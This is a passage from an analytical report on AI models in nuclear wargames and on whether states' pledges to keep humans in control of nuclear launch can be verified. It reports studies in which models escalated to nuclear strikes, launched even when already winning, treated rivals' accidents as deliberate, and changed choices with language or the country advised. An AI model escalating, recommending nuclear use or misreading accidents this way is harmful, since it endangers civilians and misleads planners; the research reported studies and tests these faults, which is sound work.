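After turn 18, Gemini could see that GPT-5.2 had made a threat and not carried it out. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would fear Gemini's nuclear superiority and fight an all-out conventional war on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets". The accident escalated the strikes by three rungs, to an attack on Gemini's capital and cities, which ended the game.

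On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced exactly the attack it chose, though Payne presents the attack as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. Gemini could not respond to the announcement because each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved. In a real crisis, satellites might detect the preparations, and the leaders could telephone each other.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation was unintended, though the instructions suggested that the models consider doing so. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate.

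### Did the rules reward escalation?

The side that acts at the higher level gains territory roughly in proportion to the gap between the two sides' levels, so a higher action gains more ground whatever the rival does. A lead of five points wins the game. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but killing civilians does not separately lower a side's score. The game counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

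Another rule makes first use more attractive by making later threats more valuable. When the program calculates territory, it counts a threat to destroy cities as only 350 unless one side has already used a nuclear weapon. The models didn't see this calculation, but they did see who gained territory after each turn.

Escalating under these rules may be just a move in a game, which tells us little about what a model would do in a real crisis. But the rules can't fully explain the escalation, because GPT-5.2 played under the same ones and repeatedly lost without using nuclear weapons.

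In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, let models write their own moves and set their own goals in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side had new tactical nuclear weapons, and they again avoided war. Nuclear weapons were used only in the third version, when one side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

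This suggests, but only tentatively, that a goal of winning may matter more than having nuclear weapons available. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since it let the models choose their moves freely and gave them no set goal. They propose separating the effects of these two changes with a few hundred runs of one model.

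### One model in three studies

Three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | Reached 450 or above in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | Reached 450 or above in 8 of 8 appearances |
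| Touchent | One decision against a rival that can't retaliate | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions about what a state should do | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country whose leaders expected to win. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. Five models launched in most runs even when their side was already certain to win. The game removes the fear of retaliation, the main reason for restraint in a real crisis, so a model's only reasons not to launch were a moral objection or a sense that the attack was unnecessary.

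*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose a response in 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. The scenarios were run repeatedly with different countries and wordings, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

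### How much do small changes matter?

Touchent found that the language a model reasoned in could change its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese when its side was already winning. With the English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when instructed to reason in English and 37 per cent when instructed to reason in Japanese.

In Japanese, the model often mentioned moral costs and the deaths of millions, though the prompt mentioned neither. This may reflect how Japanese writing treats nuclear weapons, as Touchent suggests, but none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and prompts in French also cut Claude Sonnet's launches to zero in this scenario.

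The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, the models Jensen and colleagues tested chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. For example, in a quarter of the answers about China that the researchers checked by hand, the model cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the rate of nuclear threats or use by at most about 8 percentage points.

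An informal test of a non-nuclear decision found a starker difference in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked it whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 of its own side's civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. The model attacked in 26 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Russian and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, another model from the same company, did not show this pattern.

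A model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

This instability suggests that researchers can reduce escalation without building a new model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) did so with two simple changes to the game that Rivera and colleagues had used. But if a small change to the instructions can make a model more cautious, another might reverse the effect.

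### Would people have done better?

Real leaders feared for their lives and countries, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The models look reckless by comparison, but they lose nothing in a game, and neither do human players. The American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). A fair test would have people play Payne's game under the same rules, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had a human comparison group.

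*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. It also argues that the models' training texts encourage escalation. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and few explain how to accept defeat. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training data.

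This is a plausible explanation for why Payne's models never made a concession, but it doesn't explain why they differed so much from one another, since they had presumably learned from many of the same books.

In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay reports less extreme results from more realistic scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In hundreds of runs, nuclear use was usually limited and tended to begin when one side was about to lose a regional war, not when its survival was at stake. Most wars ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay says exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. However, he had given the model material from wargames, along with military doctrine and historical cases, so the agreement does not independently confirm his results.

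### From a wargame to a real command post

These experiments are not evidence about Perimeter. Its launch rule is too simple to need a language model, and its new control component reportedly predates models like those tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their leading models in data centres, which a bunker cut off from the outside world could not reach. Russia could install a freely downloadable model in the bunker, but there is no public evidence that it has done so or given such a model authority to launch.

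The results matter more for planning and intelligence work, where a model's list of options might include a nuclear threat but no compromise. Jensen and colleagues warn that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem more normal.

Answers that vary between runs cause a separate problem. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear option in 20 per cent of runs. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but if five officers ask separately, the chance that at least one sees it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. An officer who already favours a nuclear threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one, then present the answer as independent advice.

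The way Payne's models interpreted accidents would be a serious fault in a tool for summarising intelligence. A false report or an unauthorised move can look like aggression, and an officer would be less likely to think of an innocent explanation if the summary left it out.

Panda and Reddie would still use language models to write scenarios, help human players think through a rival's likely responses and analyse notes after a game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames involving language models should not inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. For now, Matlin would use open-ended games to look for faults in the models themselves. Jensen and colleagues add that a deployed system needs its own tests, because its instructions, documents and tools could make it behave differently from the model it is built on.

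## Could anyone verify a promise to keep humans in control?

Nobody outside a country can currently check whether people control its nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control, but their statements cover different actions, and some would arguably allow a system to launch weapons automatically if a leader had switched it on in advance. American and Russian inspectors used to count each other's missiles, but no arms control treaty has covered the software that passes on a launch order.

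### What have governments promised?

In June 2022 Britain promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Two months later it joined the United States and France in promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements. In its newest statement, from May 2026, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. This wording restores "informing", which Congress had left out of its own version.

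In May 2024, an American official, Paul Dean, urged China and Russia to match these declarations, according to The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the decision but not the warnings and advice that lead to it.

Russia took longer to make such a promise. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control over weapons with AI was important, but it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they had no clear legal definition. It went further in its spring 2026 report on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to Strategic Simplicity's analysis of the report, *Messages from Moscow* (2026), Russia promised "decisive human involvement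 and judgment" in the field of nuclear weapons and called this "an absolute constant". The newsletter presents this as the first known Russian statement of its kind.

India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has said it supports the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

| Pledge | What people are to control | Does it cover an unchecked machine warning to a leader? | Could a leader switch on automatic retaliation without clearly breaking it? |
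|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Probably | No |
| United States, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes | No |
| China and the United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Arguably |
| Russia, 2026 | The "field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Arguably |

The last column matters for Perimeter. A Russian president who put it into automatic mode would have made a human decision, perhaps days before an attack and without knowing whether one would come. Russia could call this decisive human judgment. It would be harder to argue that it met the American, British and French promise, which also covers carrying out the decision.

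### Why did the nuclear powers vote against human control?

Mexico took the question to the United Nations in 2025, and on 1 December the General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other countries how they put this into practice. It isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections.

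The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

The United States, Britain and France therefore voted against a demand for something they had already promised. Their joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), objects that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeats their pledge. The complaint has some merit. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland voted in favour but also wanted more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear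 war. The Swiss delegate added that the text didn't address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons or set out how the follow-up work should proceed. Japan abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt supported the text but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition without winning over the nuclear powers.

For the United States, a likelier reason is that it doesn't want the United Nations to make any rules about AI. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one the year before. The American delegation said that trying to decide AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty" (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The broader resolution passed anyway and led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on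 military AI, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

The General Assembly also put nuclear command on its agenda for the session that began in September 2026. It is unclear whether it has adopted a second resolution on the subject.

Diplomats had another chance in spring 2026, at a conference that reviews the NPT every few years. Elbahtimy (2026) reports in *One Day To Go* that one draft of the final document called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". By 21 May the draft mentioned only discussions of the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. The conference ended the next day without an agreed document, largely because of a dispute over Iran.

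InDepthNews (2026) reported that Russia alone had opposed the wording on AI in earlier drafts, which would be odd so soon after Russia's statement. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) describe all five recognised nuclear powers working together to remove specific commitments from the document. Both accounts could be true if Russia led the opposition on AI while the others objected to different paragraphs.

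### Why is software harder to inspect than a missile?

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, counted under the treaty's rules, on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Every six months each country sent the other updated figures for its forces, and reported many movements in between. Each missile had an identifying number. Inspectors could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the covered warheads. By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

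Random checks catch large violations quickly. If a country secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors opened ten missiles at random, they would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one violation. After 30 missiles, the chance would be about 96 per cent. The country couldn't easily remove the evidence in time, because taking warheads off a missile requires heavy equipment and trained crews.

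Visiting a launch bunker would reveal much less. In a system like Perimeter, the difference between automated and automatic mode could be one line of code or the position of one switch. If the crew switched to automated mode before each inspection and back afterward, the inspectors would find nothing, however often they visited.

The host country would also have a good reason to refuse. An inspector who counts covered warheads learns little about how to defeat them, but one who reads the launch software might learn which sensors have to register an explosion, how long a communications link has to be silent, and what a valid order looks like. An attacker could use this to keep the system from triggering or to block its orders. A refusal to show inspectors the software is therefore weak evidence that a country is breaking its promise.

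### What replaced New START?

Nothing has replaced New START's inspections, which the United States and Russia paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without even an informal agreement to keep its limits, according to VCDNP's *P-5 Perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

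Russia had proposed that both sides respect the limits for another year, and Russia (2026) says the United States rejected the offer. Strategic Simplicity calls the offer empty because Russia had refused to carry out the treaty's verification measures. That is a little harsh, since satellites can count silos and submarines without anyone's permission, though they can't show how many warheads are inside a missile. The United States wanted multilateral talks instead. According to Flatoff and Kimball, a Chinese official told the NPT conference that his country "has no interest in them".

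Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia still tell each other about test launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead, and Russia says it will continue to do so and keep its communication lines open. These notices and lines reduce the risk of misreading a test, but they don't show whether a person or a machine would order a launch.

### Declarations, doctrine and definitions

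A unilateral declaration shows what a government is willing to say in public. Governments can easily evade it by lying or using vague words, which may be why it has the widest support. Suppose an outsider is 90 per cent sure that a country keeps people in control. If every country that does so would make the pledge, and nine in ten of those that don't would make it too, hearing the pledge should raise the outsider's confidence only to about 91 per cent.

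If states exchanged doctrine, they could ask follow-up questions, such as whether anyone has to approve a missile warning before it reaches the president. The May 2026 draft of the NPT document would have given each of the five recognised nuclear powers a session at future review conferences to discuss its national report, and the UN would have circulated questions in advance. Elbahtimy calls this the draft's most concrete proposal and says the five had collectively been reluctant to accept such a mechanism. Russia warned in its report that an "ill-considered policy" on transparency could increase strategic risks.

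A government can evade questions by answering vaguely or keeping its real doctrine secret, but a specific answer can be checked against other evidence. If Russia said that Perimeter had no automatic mode, for example, it would have to explain why Viktor Khalin, the general who led the system's modernisation, wrote that it had one.

Joint definitions would establish what counts as breaking the promise, though they wouldn't by themselves reveal whether a country had done so. One possible definition would forbid launching a nuclear weapon in response to an attack unless, after the attack begins, a person takes a step required for the launch. Perimeter would meet this definition in automated mode but not in automatic mode. A first strike would need a separate rule, because there would be no earlier attack. A government could still satisfy the definition by employing an officer who always obeyed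 the computer.

The General Assembly asked states to work towards "common understandings", but the Arms Control Association reports no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control into practice. Russia's objection to undefined terms could be a reason to negotiate definitions or an excuse to avoid the subject.

### Hotlines and demonstrations

A hotline helps after something has gone wrong. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects that their warning systems detected. They could extend that agreement to software faults and lost uncrewed vehicles. The other side would learn only what the caller chose to say, but an early explanation could still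 prevent a mistaken response.

A hotline caller might lie, or the other side might not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Hotlines still have more support than most of these measures, partly because governments can use them without revealing secrets.

Demonstrations would let foreign officers watch the procedure itself, for instance a crew receiving and checking a practice order. In a partial precedent around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers in Colorado watched missile-warning data together because both countries worried that the date change would cause computer errors. The two countries later agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow but never did.

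A demonstration could show that a system has a place for a human decision, but not that it always waits for one, because the hosts could leave automatic mode off during the visit. The purchase records for Russia's Kosvinsky bunker have the same weakness as evidence. No nuclear-armed government appears to be offering a demonstration of its launch procedures.

### Limits on weapons that others can see

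Governments could instead limit hardware. A ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines would prohibit Poseidon and North Korea's Haeil whatever software they used, so inspectors wouldn't have to read any code. New START did not limit Poseidon, because it covered only heavy bombers and long-range missiles based on land or at sea. The 1971 Seabed Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. That might rule out leaving a Poseidon there to wait for a signal, but it doesn't stop a submarine from carrying one.

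Satellites can already photograph the submarines built for Poseidon, and inspectors could count the launch tubes. Cheating would be easier with smaller vehicles, because an uncrewed submarine built to lay mines could secretly carry a nuclear warhead. Radiation detectors might partly solve this, since New START allowed inspectors to use them to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. But after the inspectors left, a country could install a warhead it had stored elsewhere.

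The United States has a clear interest in such a limit. Its delegate told the UN that Poseidon and similar Russian systems were "novel and destabilizing", and an early draft of the NPT document called for a successor to New START covering all types of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Russia would probably demand limits on American missile defence in return, because it presents Poseidon as a response to it.

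A wider limit on autonomous weapons looks less likely. Opposition from countries including the United States and Russia weakened an agreement at UN talks in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Hardware limits also don't solve most of the problem, because an ordinary silo missile looks the same from space whether an officer or a computer would order its launch.

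### Could inspectors check software without reading it?

Inspectors could use cryptography to check whether a program has changed without seeing its code. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and altering even one comma in the file produces a different string. A country could give its rival the string for its launch software. On a later visit, inspectors could watch a computer calculate the string again. If the two strings matched, the file would almost certainly be the same.

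That wouldn't show the inspectors what the software does, but a zero-knowledge proof might. This is a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A country could in principle use it to prove that its program never issues a launch order without an officer's input. This seems feasible for a short fixed rule but would be far harder for a neural network with billions of parameters.

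The main weakness is physical. A proof about a file doesn't show that the computer in the bunker is running that file. The inspectors' display could be rigged to show the expected string, or a second computer in another bunker could send the order. A mode switch might also be outside the program.

People working on nuclear disarmament have faced a similar problem with warheads. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed a device that measures a warhead's radiation but shows inspectors only a red or green light. The host fears that the device contains a hidden recorder, and the inspectors worry that the green light is rigged. One remedy is to build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. A country could apply this to a few standard launch computers, but only if the inspectors knew about every computer that could send an order.

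Support for the technical work is uneven. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. Egypt voted for the proposal, and the United States voted against it, citing the cost. The group might not study launch software, and no nuclear-armed government appears to have endorsed inspections of its own launch software.

### Do unverifiable pledges help?

The best argument for pledges is that they can affect the country that makes them, even if its rivals don't believe them. Officers and legislators who dislike a proposed system can say that it breaks a public promise. A pledge also makes it harder for a government to frighten others with the threat of automatic retaliation. Russia, for example, can't easily call human judgment an "absolute constant" and then claim in the next crisis that nobody could stop the Dead Hand.

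Most leaders probably want to keep control of their own nuclear weapons anyway. This makes their pledges to keep humans in control more believable, but it also means that the pledges change less. A pledge is most likely to matter when a government is most tempted to automate, such as when it fears a decapitation strike, but that is also when it has the most reason to break the pledge secretly.

The argument that pledges give false comfort is mainly that they leave some risks out. If the greatest danger is a person acting on a false warning, a promise that a person will make the final decision does little to reduce it. The Arms Control Association calls the commitments meaningful first steps but says they don't fully address some of the risks experts have identified. Governments can also use a pledge as an excuse to do nothing more, as when three governments repeated theirs while voting against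 the UN resolution.

Broad pledges are more useful than narrow ones because outsiders can compare them with public documents. In May 2026, the United States promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing the president's decisions. That September, the Pentagon asked companies for missile-threat software that could run fully automatically. The request is consistent with the promise if a person checks the software's conclusions before they reach the president, and members of Congress could ask who that person is. The Biden-Xi pledge wouldn't raise that question because it covers only the decision itself.
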